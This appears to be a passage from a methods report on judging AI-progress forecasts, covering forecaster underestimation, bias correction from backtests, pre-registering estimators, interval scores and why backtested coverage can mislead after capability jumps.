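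In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about long-term risks, including those from AI. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that have since been resolved, and finds that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

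According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the experts gave a probability of 21.4 per cent to the result that models reached on MATH, 25 per cent to the result on MMLU and 43.5 per cent to the result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. None of these forecasts is a serious error alone. The probability of all three results together would be about 2 per cent if they were independent, but it is higher because the same advances raise scores on all three tests. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the AI outcomes that occurred, while the superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent.

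AI 2027, a prominent scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research within about two years. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Part of the error was in the starting point. The AI Futures Project now thinks it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, because METR's trial that found a slowdown had not yet come out.

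The record for judging forecasting methods is short. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration (whether stated probabilities match how often events occur). They call for institutions independent of the organisations being forecast to systematically compare influential models with outcomes.

### How past errors bias an estimated effect

If a method usually predicts too little progress, its baseline is too low, which makes a harmful shock look harmless or even helpful. Suppose a developer would have reached Opus 4.6's time horizon of 719 minutes without a shock, but a long pause held it to 400. The true effect is −319 minutes, but the estimated effect against the METR-based forecast of 191 minutes is +209, so the pause appears to have more than doubled the developer's time horizon.

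A baseline like AI 2027's has the opposite bias. If it predicts a gain of 14 index points in a year and progress runs at 65 per cent of that pace, the developer gains 9.1 points, and the 4.9-point shortfall would look like the effect of a shock even if there was none.

An analyst can correct for a consistent bias by adding the average backtest error to the baseline. If the actual score was on average 2 points above the forecast in eight backtests, an estimated effect of +0.5 becomes −1.5. If the eight errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correction has a standard error of 0.7 points, which the analyst should include in the interval.

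The correction works only if the next error resembles the earlier ones. METR's forecasts were too low while progress was speeding up, so the correction would make the baseline too high if the pace then returned to normal. Errors in industry-wide forecasts are also a poor guide to errors in forecasts for one developer. Estimating the correction from backtests on the developer's own record is better, even though there will be few of them.

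### Registering the estimator in advance

Backtests lose much of their value if the analyst uses them to choose the method. Suppose ten estimators all produce intervals with a true coverage of 80 per cent, and each is tested on ten outcomes. If their results were independent, there would be a 68 per cent chance that at least one estimator's intervals contained all ten outcomes. Estimators that use the same data have similar errors, so the real chance is lower, but the best backtest result will still tend to overstate that estimator's coverage.

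Registering the estimator before the shock prevents this. The analyst publishes the measure, the pre-shock window, the form of the trend, the rule for choosing comparison developers and the method for calculating the interval, preferably as working code. The registration should also state which score counts if the developer releases several models, and what the analyst will do if it releases none.

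An analyst can prepare for a security incident of unknown date by publishing a one-year spending forecast for every leading developer each quarter. When a shock occurs, the last forecast published before it becomes the baseline. Forecasts for developers and periods without a shock continue to test the uncertainty bounds, and hindsight can't influence them. After three years, each developer that had no shock would have nine completed forecasts covering overlapping periods.

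If the shock has already happened, as with Anthropic's postponed training run, the analyst can still register the method before the next model has any scores. But the analyst will already know about the shock and may have an opinion about its effect.

### Scoring the intervals

Coverage alone is a poor way to compare methods, because very wide intervals almost always contain the true value. An analyst could even get exactly 80 per cent coverage by publishing extremely wide intervals eight times out of ten and extremely narrow ones the other two times.

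The interval score, a standard remedy in statistics, penalises both width and misses. For an interval from L to U with a stated coverage of 1 − α,

score = (U − L) + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and a lower score is better. For 80 per cent intervals, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as 10 points of width.

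| 80 per cent interval | Score if the outcome is 156 | Score if the outcome is 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 to 157 | 4 | 14 |
| 150 to 160 | 10 | 10 |
| 140 to 170 | 30 | 30 |

The narrow interval scores best if it contains the actual value, but scores worse than the middle one if it misses by a single point. The widest interval always contains the actual value but scores badly. An analyst gets the best expected score by stating an interval with a 10 per cent chance of a miss on each side, so overstating or understating the uncertainty does not help.

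For the time horizon, it makes sense to measure the score in doublings. If someone had used 163 to 254 minutes as a 95 per cent prediction interval for Opus 4.6, the interval would have been 0.6 doublings wide and the observed value would have fallen 1.5 doublings outside it. With α at 0.05, the score would have been 0.6 + 40 × 1.5, or about 61. A very cautious interval of 60 to 1,000 minutes would have scored 4.1.

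### Why an interval can pass and still fail

A trend that passes a test on past data may still forecast badly, as METR's did. Kwa and colleagues checked whether the trend from 2023 to 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, also fitted the years back to 2019. In the first version of their paper, the two growth rates agreed to within 11 per cent, but the forecast for the following year was too low by a factor of almost four.

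A real shock adds problems that placebo tests cannot reproduce. Conformal intervals, for instance, assume that the shock leaves the random errors unchanged. But after a security incident, a developer may release models less regularly or test them differently, so its scores could vary more around the baseline than before. Placebo tests also leave out spillovers, because rivals don't respond to a false date that an analyst picks years later.

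The timing of shocks matters as well. Suppose an interval has 95 per cent coverage in ordinary periods, which make up nine-tenths of the record, and 45 per cent coverage just after an exceptional model. Its overall coverage is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent

so it passes a backtest at the 90 per cent level. If developers pause mainly when a model turns out to be exceptionally capable, as OpenAI did with Astra, the interval will contain the true value in fewer than half of the cases that matter. An analyst can look for this by calculating coverage separately for forecasts made just after a large jump in capability. With eight earlier models, though, there may be only one or two such forecasts to count.
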